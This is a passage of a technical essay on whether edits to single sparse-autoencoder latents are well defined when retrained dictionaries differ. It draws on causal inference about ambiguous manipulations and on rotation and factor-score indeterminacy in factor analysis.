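# Whether edits to single sparse-autoencoder latents are well defined when the dictionary is not unique

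## Sparse dictionaries and how a latent is edited

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a big learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to find out what a language model represents, and to change what it does by turning single entries up or down. These edits are easy to make, but it is less clear whether they are well defined. A second SAE for the same model often has a different dictionary, which makes it hard to know what an edit to one entry of the first dictionary changes in the model's representation.

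### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a vector of numbers attached to it, its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central activation is the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer as

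hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here Attn, the attention part, moves information between tokens, the MLP transforms each token's vector separately, and h′ₗ is the total after attention's output is added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add another vector at some layer and let the later layers compute with it. All the edits in this section work that way.

A single neuron usually does not stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, and this explanation assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a neuron.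 A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that when features are rare enough, a network does store more of them than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

The claims that large models represent features as single directions and that they store those features in superposition are both still hypotheses. Barez and colleagues list representations that do not fit single directions, and they point out that neurons responding to several features do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. The network's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature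 and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two, even though nothing is in superposition.

### The autoencoder

If only a few features are present at a time, an activation should be close to a short sum of directions, and one can try to learn the directions from a large pile of activations. An SAE does this with two layers. Call the activation x. For each of its m latents (m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions), the encoder computes a score and turns it into a latent activation:

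pⱼ = wⱼ·x + aⱼ,  zⱼ = σ(pⱼ)

The vector wⱼ and the number aⱼ are learned, and σ is a function that sets most scores to zero. The list z = (z₁, …, zₘ) is the code of x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Dz + b = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

where b is a learned bias and the columns dᵢ of D, usually of length one, are the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

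The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes total latent activation with weight λ. If the dᵢ did not have fixed length, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing x̂ by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. The loss does not depend on what the model later does with x. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output is never used in training and can therefore serve as a check on the latent.

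The dictionaries can be very large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

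A latent therefore has two vectors, wⱼ for detecting and dⱼ for writing, which can point in different directions. When Neel Nanda independently replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). This difference helps to keep similar latents from firing on each other's inputs. For example, in one dictionary Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose decoder directions were similar but whose encoder vectors were further apart.

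SAEs differ mainly in their activation function σ. ReLU keeps positive scores, sets negative ones to zero, and relies on the L1 penalty for further sparsity. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it lowers a latent's activation even where the latent clearly applies. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, keeps scores above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty; k is commonly between 32 and 150. For example, if four latents have scores 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, ReLU returns 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 2 returns 3.0 and three zeros, and TopK with k = 2 returns 3.0, 1.2 and two zeros.

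The choice of activation function matters for editing. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends on its own weights and threshold. Under TopK, it also depends on the other latents' scores. In the example, raising the third score from 0.4 to 1.3 turns off the second latent, even though the second latent's own score is unchanged.

The usual measure of fit is explained variance,

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

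with x̄ the mean activation. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list it beside L0, the average number of active latents per input, since each is easy to improve by giving up the other. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for all three of their dictionaries. Another way to measure fit is to put x̂ in the place of x and watch the model's predictions. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to prediction, and one of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

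### Labels

Training numbers the latents but doesn't name them, and because there are thousands or millions, researchers mostly have another language model do it. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude samples of text on which a latent fired and had it write an explanation. Claude then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on 540 tokens of fresh text, and the explanation was scored by the rank correlation between the predicted and true values. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to judge which next tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for explanations of neurons and 50% for guessing.

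These are input-side labels, which describe the text on which the encoder fires. Shu and colleagues also cover output-side labels, such as the vocabulary words whose output vectors align best with dⱼ, and cite recent findings that these labels are the better guide to controlling a model. One latent can thus have two labels, one for each of its vectors, and an editor should know which kind they are reading.

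A good input-side score also doesn't show that a latent fires every time its concept comes up. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations per latent for a few hand-picked latents, and the strong activations fitted their labels very well. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the same study, weak activations fitted less well (the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires faintly on other San Francisco landmarks), and it was harder to measure how completely a latent covers its concept. For ablation, coverage is the important property, because switching off a latent changes nothing where it was already inactive.

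### Ablation, clamping and steering

Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. Then

x = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e

holds exactly. Now set latent j to a new value c and leave every other term alone, e included. The bias, the other latents and the error all cancel, and the activation changes by (c − zⱼ)dⱼ. This is clamping. Ablation is the case c = 0. Steering skips the code and adds a chosen multiple α of the direction.

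| Edit | Change to x if the error is kept | Change to x if the edited reconstruction replaces x |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −zⱼdⱼ | −zⱼdⱼ − e |
| Clamping to c | (c − zⱼ)dⱼ | (c − zⱼ)dⱼ − e |
| Steering by α | αdⱼ | αdⱼ − e |

Papers differ on whether an edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues kept it by subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the activation at each token and running the rest of the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also keep it, and they define mean-ablation, which moves the latent to a fixed reference value instead of zero. The clamping formula in *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, adds the original error back after the edit. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the edited reconstruction replaces the activation passed to the next component, and restoring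 the error is optional. *SAIF* (2025), on steering how models follow instructions, describes adding the scaled direction to the SAE's output, which, read literally, also drops the error unless it is added back.

At 65% explained variance, the reconstruction error e holds 35% of the variance of the activations, and removing it disturbs the model even when no latent changes. Anyone who edits by replacement should therefore compare the result with a run on the unedited reconstruction, because a comparison with the untouched model mixes the effect of the latent with the effect of losing e. Different SAEs also leave different errors, so the same replacement edit can have different effects in two SAEs even if latent j is identical in both.

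The most famous demonstrations of latent editing use clamping. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum observed activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They also clamped a latent that fires on errors in code. When they set it to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have had without the bug. No input could have produced this negative value, since a ReLU encoder never returns one.

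At such strengths, clamping is nearly equivalent to steering. If the latent's maximum is M, clamping it to 10M adds between 9M and 10M times dⱼ at every token. The two edits are identical where the latent is inactive. At low targets the difference between them can be larger, and clamping can even lower a latent that was already above the target. In *AxBench*, with targets from 0.4 to 100 times the maximum, clamping steered worse on average than plain addition, though the results improved markedly from a 2-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one. Using a variant of clamping that only raises the latent made no significant difference.

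### Which part of the latent an edit uses

Steering by α requires only the latent's direction dⱼ. Ablation also requires its activation zⱼ, which comes from the encoder. Two latents with the same direction therefore give the same edit when steered, but can give different edits when ablated. Suppose both have direction d, and on some token the first has activation 4 and the second has activation 0. Steering with either adds αd, but ablating the first removes 4d and ablating the second removes nothing.

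Guo and colleagues give the general form. Let F be some output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let ∇F be its gradient, which records how fast F changes as each entry of x changes. For a small edit Δ, the effect on F is about Δ·∇F. If the error is kept, the average effects over many prompts are approximately

steering: α × average of (dⱼ·∇F)

ablation: −average of (zⱼ × (dⱼ·∇F))

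The gradient is a property of the model, and the SAE enters only through the edit. In the second line, the encoder determines how much weight each prompt gets. Ablating a latent can have a large average effect if the latent fires where the model is sensitive to dⱼ, or almost none if it fires elsewhere. The approximation can fail for large edits because the gradient changes over the course of the edit.

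The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked latents by a statistical score for how strongly their activations are associated with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked the example afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

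A fourth operation, *directional ablation*, has a confusingly similar name. *AbsTopK* (2025) discusses it alongside latent clamping. Directional ablation removes the component of x along a unit vector d, which is (d·x)d, without using an encoder. Latent ablation removes zⱼdⱼ, where zⱼ depends on the encoder weights wⱼ. Since wⱼ and dⱼ can differ considerably, the two methods can remove different amounts. "Ablating the refusal direction" and "ablating the refusal latent" are therefore different edits.

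### The hope of 2023

In early work, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. Edits to latents would then be edits to these features. A smaller dictionary would summarise the same features more coarsely, so the exact number of latents would matter less than it might seem to. They had some evidence for this view. When they compared SAEs from two separately trained one-layer models, the typical latent had a close counterpart in the other model, with a median correlation of 0.72 between their activations, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they cautioned that some features might form continuous families, which may have no unique description as a finite list of directions.

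Barez and colleagues report that retraining with only the random seed changed often recovers fewer than half of the latents, which casts doubt on whether the dictionary is unique. Larger dictionaries did not remove this doubt, because latents kept splitting into narrower ones as the dictionary grew.

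## Stating an edit so that it can be judged well defined

Suppose an engineer ablates an SAE latent labeled "deception", and the model's answer to a question changes from false to true. The engineer might claim any of three things. The arithmetic claim is that subtracting this latent's contribution at these tokens changed this answer. The label claim is that suppressing "the deception latent" changes it. The variable claim is that the model has an internal variable for deception and the edit switched it off. If another training run would have produced a different dictionary, the arithmetic claim still holds, but the label claim may not. The variable claim needs evidence beyond what any dictionary alone can provide.

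### Three claims about one edit

The arithmetic claim is always well defined when the weights of the model and the SAE are fixed. The edit is an explicit vector, and anyone with both sets of weights can add it and get the same result. The claim is narrow because it concerns only one set of SAE weights.

A label can mislead even when there is only one dictionary. Most labels come from the text on which a latent fires, and Guo and colleagues prove that such evidence does not generally determine an edit's effect. They take a model output F and add a linear term that is zero on every activation the prompts produce but nonzero along the edit. The altered output matches F on all the data, so every correlation stays the same, but the edit's effect can take any value. The argument applies whenever the average edit points partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. In their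 tests, with at most eleven prompts in a group, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. The actual model's gradient provides the information missing from the data, and across four pairs of model and SAE it predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to the activations.

When there are several dictionaries, the label must also pick out a latent in each one. Two SAEs may each have a latent that fits the label "deception", but these latents may write different directions or fire on different tokens. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses toy models with known features, warns that a latent's decoder direction can match the right feature while its encoder never fires when that feature is present, so ablation has nothing to remove.

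The variable claim could fail even if every dictionary gave the same effect. For example, all of them might contain a direction that stops the false answer by damaging the model's processing of the question.

### The test

To test the label claim, one has to state everything that could vary. The starting point is a set of SAEs that are equally good by stated criteria. They might share a model, a layer, a training distribution and a number of latents, and all reach 80% explained variance with at most 50 active latents per token. Then comes an editing rule, which takes any SAE in the set and returns an edit. The rule says how to find the latent, whether to ablate, clamp or steer, how strongly, at which tokens, and whether to keep the reconstruction error. The engineer also names the inputs, an output F and a tolerance τ. If SAE S changes the activation x by Δ_S(x), the effect of the edit is

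E_S(x) = F(x + Δ_S(x)) − F(x)

The edit is well defined for those inputs and that output if

|E_S(x) − E_S′(x)| ≤ τ

for every two SAEs S and S′ in the set and every named input x. A weaker version compares only averages over the inputs, which can agree while individual inputs disagree.

"Ablate the latent whose activation best predicts human ratings of deception on these 500 texts" is an editing rule in this sense. "Ablate latent 4,817" is not, because latents are numbered arbitrarily and latent 4,817 in another SAE is unrelated. The rule must not choose latents by their effect on the test inputs, because edits chosen that way will agree by construction. The tolerance must also be small compared with the effect, because edits that do nothing under any dictionary agree perfectly.

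Nobody can check every equally good SAE, so the claim that an edit is well defined can only be tested on a sample of retrained ones. Agreement among them is evidence for the claim, but one clear disagreement refutes it. Agreement can't be measured with a single SAE, and the choice of SAE can change the result. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) ran one causal test on 15 dictionaries and found that the answer depended on the dictionary.

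This test asks for less than identifiability does. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. If that holds closely enough, ablations agree too. For two matched latents with unit directions d and d′ and activations z and z′, the triangle inequality gives

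‖zd − z′d′‖ ≤ |z − z′| + |z′| ‖d − d′‖

Steering by a fixed amount adds αd to the activation, where d is the latent's direction, while ablation removes zd and so also depends on the code z. Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, which means steering can be well defined where ablation is not. The reverse can happen when signs are ambiguous. Reversing both d and z leaves zd unchanged, so ablation is unaffected, but steering by +α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

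### Two dictionaries for the same plane

Equally good dictionaries can disagree about the same activation. Suppose an activation has components (3, 1) in some plane, and everything outside the plane stays fixed. Dictionary A has the directions A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1). Dictionary B has B₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and B₂ = (1, −1)/√2, which are A's directions turned by 45 degrees with one sign reversed. Factor analysis has the same freedom, known there as rotation. The codes are (3, 1) under A and (2√2, √2) under B. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly with two active latents, so neither fit nor the number of active latents distinguishes them.

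The cosine similarity of A₁ and B₁ is 0.707, just above the common threshold of 0.7 for calling two latents matched. But ablating them gives different results:

| Edit | Activation left | Output reading the first coordinate | Output reading the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A₁ | (0, 1) | falls by 3 | unchanged |
| Ablate B₁ | (1, −1) | falls by 2 | falls by 2 |
| Ablate B₂ | (2, 2) | falls by 1 | rises by 1 |
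| Remove the whole plane | (0, 0) | falls by 3 | falls by 1 |

If the output is read from the second coordinate, whether the edit changes it depends on the choice of dictionary. Matching latents by cosine similarity doesn't help either, because A₁ is equally close to B₁ and B₂, and ablating B₂ raises the output.

Ablating two latents with the same direction can have different effects, because how much a latent contributes depends on which other latents are in its dictionary. Let dictionary C have C₁ = (1, 0) and C₂ = (1, 1)/√2. The code of (3, 1) in C is (2, √2), since 2(1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). C₁ and A₁ have a cosine of 1, so steering with either is the same edit. But ablating A₁ removes 3 from the first coordinate, while ablating C₁ removes only 2, because C₂ contributes the other 1.

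Removing the whole plane gives the same result under all three dictionaries, because each pair of directions spans the same plane. This is an example of recovery up to blocks, in which the data may determine a group of coordinates without determining any single coordinate inside it. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes this for causal variables. The resulting edit is coarser, because an engineer who wanted to lower only the first coordinate also lowers the second.

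Whether sparsity distinguishes A from B depends on the inputs. If every activation has the form (x, y) with x > y > 0, both dictionaries always need two latents, so sparsity favors neither. If instead half the activations are (3, 1), a quarter are (3, 0) and a quarter are (0, 1), A needs 1.5 latents on average. B still needs two for each activation, and for (0, 1) one of B's latents would have to be negative, which a ReLU or TopK SAE does not normally allow. So sparsity favors A if each of A's directions sometimes occurs without the other. Many activations like (2, 2) would count in B's favor, since B needs one latent for them and A needs two.

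Both directions must occur alone in some inputs. Without the (0, 1) inputs, C does as well as A, with one latent for (3, 0) and two for (3, 1), and ablating the first latent again has different effects in A and C. Nelson and colleagues' identifiability theorem includes a similar assumption, which rules out pairs of latents that always occur together.

When two dictionaries need the same number of active latents, an L1 penalty can still separate them, but which one it favours can depend on the activation. For (3, 1), the total latent activation is 4 under A and 3√2 ≈ 4.24 under B, so the penalty favours A. For (3, 2), it is 5 under A and still 4.24 under B, so the penalty favours B. The penalty may therefore select a dictionary because of the activations' angles, even when the two directions in each dictionary always occur together.

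### Why an effect can be unique when the dictionary is not

In the example, ablating A₁ and ablating B₁ have different effects on both outputs but the same effect on a third output F, defined as twice the first coordinate plus the second. Ablating A₁ lowers F by 2 × 3 = 6, and ablating B₁ lowers it by 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The two edits differ by the vector (−1, 2), and moving along that direction does not change F. The effect on F is therefore identified for this input, even though the dictionary is not.

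The two ablations do not agree on every input. For the activation (4, 1), ablating A₁ lowers F by 8 and ablating B₁ lowers it by 7.5. This difference of 0.5 is within a tolerance of 1 but not within a tolerance of 0.1, so a claim that an edit is well defined has to specify the inputs and the tolerance.

Such agreement is easy to get when activations have many dimensions. To first order, a small edit changes an output on one prompt only through the edit's component along that output's gradient. If activations have 4,000 dimensions and the test uses one output on 100 prompts, at least 3,900 dimensions have no first-order effect on any of the results. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to show that a steering vector's effect does not determine a unique direction. Adding any vector that has no first-order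 effect on later layers leaves the steering effect unchanged to first order.

They also tested this on two language models and five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they steered with the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts, then added a random unit vector at right angles to it. With ten random vectors, the mean change in trait scores was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.131 for Qwen2.5-3B, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. In another test, vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with them gave trait scores that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

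These results are partly reassuring for someone editing a model, because retraining an SAE could change a latent's direction without changing its effect, but they don't show that this happens. A random vector lies mostly outside the few directions that an output is sensitive to, whereas two SAEs trained on the same activations differ in directions that the data occupy. A trait classifier can also give similar scores to texts that differ in other ways. Two steering vectors that barely affect a trait will get similar scores whatever their directions.

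### Ambiguous manipulations

Spirtes and Scheines describe a similar problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In their invented numbers, total cholesterol is "medium" if one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium may raise the risk or lower it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the value it sets does not determine the underlying values.

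A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If the trial used a drug that happens to raise HDL, it would find a risk of 0.1, and the data would not show that another drug could reach the same total cholesterol with a risk of 0.8. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes this problem in real diet studies, some of which found that higher total cholesterol lowered heart disease while others found the opposite.

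Whether an effect is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines change their numbers so that both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a heart disease risk of 0.3. The effect on heart disease is then determinate, although the manipulation still covers two different changes. The effect on a disease that depends only on HDL remains indeterminate, at 0.2 or 0.9. Similarly, A₁ and B₁ give the same result for one output and different results for others.

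Total cholesterol discards information, because nobody can recover LDL and HDL from their sum. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that what counts as a manipulation of one variable can depend on the choice of variables even when both descriptions carry the same information. In his example, two particles can be described by their positions P and Q or by C = 2P + Q and D = P + 2Q. Suppose P = 2 and Q = 3, so C = 7 and D = 8. Setting P to 0 and leaving Q alone changes both C and D, to 3 and 6. Setting C to 4 and leaving D alone changes both positions, to P = 0 and Q = 4. Each action changes one variable in one description and two in the other, so "change only this" has no meaning until someone specifies the other variables.

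The two-dictionary example works the same way. In B's terms, ablating B₁ changes one latent and leaves the other at √2. In A's terms, it lowers the first latent from 3 to 1 and the second from 1 to −1. In the particle example, P and Q might be called the real variables because they belong to separate places. Spirtes replies that many variables, such as inflation and national income, have no separate places. Directions in one activation vector don't either. *Green and grue causal variables* extends his result to linear structural equation models and examines how far interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, can help choose among sets of variables. An SAE's sparsity criterion is one such preference for simplicity.

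Unlike a doctor, who may not know what a drug did to a patient's LDL and HDL, the engineer can print the exact change an edit made to the activation. The ambiguity is in the description "suppress the latent for X" and in what one can predict from it about a different SAE. Testing is also much easier than in medicine, because the engineer can run the same model on the same prompt once with each SAE's edit.

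SAE codes also differ from Spirtes's variables. His two descriptions have the same number of variables and translate into each other exactly, but an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so many codes can produce the same activation, and the encoder selects one. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to variables that have non-causal relations like these. In one of its examples, temperature appears in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Setting the Fahrenheit value to 104 has no consistent result if the usual cause still holds the Celsius value at 35, so the paper adds an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. Ablating a latent also overrides an equation, the one the encoder uses to compute that latent. Encoding the edited activation again may give a code that differs from the edited one. Under TopK, for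 example, another latent can take the ablated one's place.

### Saying that a variable was set

The variable claim needs a rule for which actions count as setting the variable. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show how easily that rule becomes circular. It is circular if an action counts as an intervention on X only when it produces the results that the causal model predicts for an intervention on X. Every model that fits the observational data then passes every experiment, because a failed prediction shows only that the action was not an intervention on X. They prove that four requirements, each seemingly reasonable, together force this circular reading.

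Their version of the cholesterol case shows how a stricter rule can prove a model wrong. Heart disease is a score with mean 2 × LDL − HDL, and the two kinds of cholesterol vary independently with equal spread. A model that contains only total cholesterol fits the data with a slope of ½. An action that raises average LDL by one unit also raises average total cholesterol by one unit, so the model predicts that the score rises by ½, but it rises by 2. If the rule already counts this action as an intervention on total cholesterol, the model is wrong. Without the rule, a defender of the model can reply that the action was an intervention on something else.

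If ablating a deception latent fails to stop deception in a new setting, its defender can likewise always say that it was not the true deception latent. The engineer can prevent this by specifying the editing rule, the outputs that should change and the outputs that should stay the same before running the test.

Disagreement between dictionaries does not by itself refute the variable claim. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong discusses a proposal similar to the test above, which counts an intervention as well defined if all versions of it give the same outcome. He objects that outcomes can differ for two reasons. The variable may lump together parts with different effects, as total cholesterol does, or it may have a definite effect while some of the interventions also affect the outcome in another way. For instance, exercise and dieting both reduce obesity, but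 exercise may also lower mortality directly. In the two-dictionary example, if the model uses the first coordinate, ablating B₁ is a poor way to intervene on that coordinate because it also changes the second. The disagreement between A₁ and B₁ then reflects a poor edit and leaves open whether the model has the variable.

Agreement between dictionaries does not establish the variable claim either. Jørgensen and colleagues note that developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on written principles, and that no shared convention settles whether these are the same intervention. Ablating a latent is another possible intervention on honesty. Even if it reduced false answers by the same amount under every dictionary, someone would still have to specify how much else in the model can change before the edit no longer counts as an intervention on honesty.

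## What factor analysis learned from non-unique factors

For about a century, psychologists have dealt with data that different descriptions fit equally well. Their method, factor analysis, explains the correlations among many measured variables using a few unmeasured ones, called factors. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to explain why pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a single factor of general intelligence, g. Later users found that factors can fail to be unique in two ways. Rotating a set of factors can produce a different set that fits the data equally well. Even after a rotation is chosen, the test scores don't determine each person's score on a factor.

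### Rotation

Suppose many people take p tests, and let x be one person's scores, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The factor model is

x = Λξ + ε

Here ξ lists the person's values on m factors, with m smaller than p. The table Λ holds the loadings, which are the weights of the factors in each test, and ε is the part of each test that the factors leave out. If the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and Ψ is the covariance matrix of ε, the tests have covariance matrix

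Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Now take any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which QQᵀ = I. Replace the loadings Λ by ΛQ and the factors ξ by Qᵀξ. Then

(ΛQ)(Qᵀξ) = Λξ  and  (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

All test scores and covariances stay the same, and the new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1. If the factors are normally distributed, the two versions also have the same likelihood. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) concludes from this that data alone cannot reveal the true loadings. With enough tests, the data can determine ΛΛᵀ, and therefore the subspace spanned by the columns of Λ, but not the columns themselves.

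In this invented example, the last two columns are the first two turned by 45 degrees:

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Verbal over spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Analogies | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Mental rotation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Map reading | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Paper folding | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.42 |

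Both pairs of factors imply a correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and reading, and of 0 between any verbal and any spatial test. One psychologist could report two separate abilities while another reported a general ability plus a tendency to be better with words than with shapes, and testing more people would not settle their disagreement.

The rotation is even less constrained if the factors may be correlated. According to *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026), an analyst needs at least m² − m extra restrictions to fix the rotation of m factors, which is 2 for two factors and 90 for ten.

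### Simple structure

To choose between solutions, Louis Thurstone proposed that a scientifically meaningful one has simple structure, meaning that most tests depend on only a few of the factors and Λ has many zeros. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, applies this idea by picking the Q that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns. The variance is high when a few loadings are large and the rest are close to zero. The sum is 0.136 for the verbal and spatial factors and 0.007 for the other pair, so varimax selects verbal and spatial. The data are no more likely under that pair, though, so the choice is only as reliable as varimax's added assumption that factors have simple structure.

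Even if the assumption is true and the real loadings are sparse, varimax can miss them. In an example with seven tests, three load 0.8 on the first factor only, three load 0.8 on the second only, and one loads 0.6 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Even with unlimited data, varimax turns the axes about one degree away from the truth, which gives each of the six single-factor tests a loading of about 0.014 on the other factor, where its true loading is zero. This happens because the varimax criterion is smooth, so for a small turn, the gain from the mixed test is proportional to the angle, while the loss from the single-factor tests is proportional to the angle squared.

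*Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that smooth, symmetric criteria have this bias in a broad range of settings. The bias can be as large as the sampling error, and nobody can estimate it from the data and subtract it, because it depends only on the unknown true loadings. But the paper cites recent proofs that varimax's bias shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows, under certain assumptions about the loadings.

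A criterion with a kink at zero avoids the problem. The simplest is to minimise the sum of the absolute loadings. In the seven-test example, turning the axes by a small angle t (in radians) adds about 4.8t to the pure tests' total and changes the mixed test's total by only about 0.3t, so the true loadings remain the minimum. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, study a family of such criteria and give conditions under which the rotated loadings converge to the true sparse ones as the sample grows. The method of Cui and colleagues also has a kink at zero. For many sparse patterns, it recovers the true loadings exactly with unlimited data, even when the factors are correlated. The analyst must know the number of factors, and for every factor, the pure tests (those that load on it alone) must outnumber the tests that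 cluster around any one mixed direction.

Sparsity can settle the rotation, but not every pattern of zeros is enough to determine the loadings. Sturma's *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* examines when the data determine the loadings up to sign if the positions of the zeros are known. It considers patterns in which the factors can be ordered so that each one affects some test that no later factor affects. With at most seven tests and three factors, there are 562 such patterns, and only 174 of them determine the loadings for almost all parameter values. The others fail because the covariances don't determine how much of each test's variance comes from ε.

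### Deciding whether two factors are the same

Factor analysts also had to decide whether a factor from one study had turned up again in another. Their usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which Cyril Burt had introduced in 1948. For two columns of loadings a and b on the same tests it is

Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σⱼ aⱼ² × Σⱼ bⱼ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of two columns of factor loadings. Researchers commonly read values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values of 0.95 or more as the same factor. The cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.95 correspond to angles of about 32 and 18 degrees.

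The verbal factor and the general factor in the table have a congruence of 0.707, so they would barely count as a match under the SAE threshold of 0.7, while a psychometrician would treat them as different. The cut-offs differ because high congruence is easy to get among six tests with mostly positive loadings, whereas two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost at right angles, so a cosine of 0.7 there is very unlikely to be chance. But showing that one direction can replace the other in an edit requires much stronger evidence than ruling out chance.

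### Factor scores

When there is only one factor, rotation can change only its sign. But even knowing the loadings exactly does not uniquely determine the factor itself. In a 1928 review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*, the mathematician Edwin B. Wilson pointed out that many different variables could serve as g, Spearman's general factor.

The reason is a matter of counting. For each person there are p test scores and p + 1 unknowns, the factor and the p unique parts. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, describes what the solutions look like. Every admissible factor has the form

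f = f̂ + u

where f̂ is the best linear prediction of the factor from the tests, and u is any variable at all that is uncorrelated with the tests, scaled so that f has variance 1. One can't simply drop u and call f̂ the factor. Its variance is too small, and Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the tests can satisfy the model's assumptions.

Let ρ² be the variance of f̂, which is also the squared correlation between the factor and its best prediction. The variance of u is then 1 − ρ². If f̂ + u is admissible, so is f̂ − u, and the correlation between these two is

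ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

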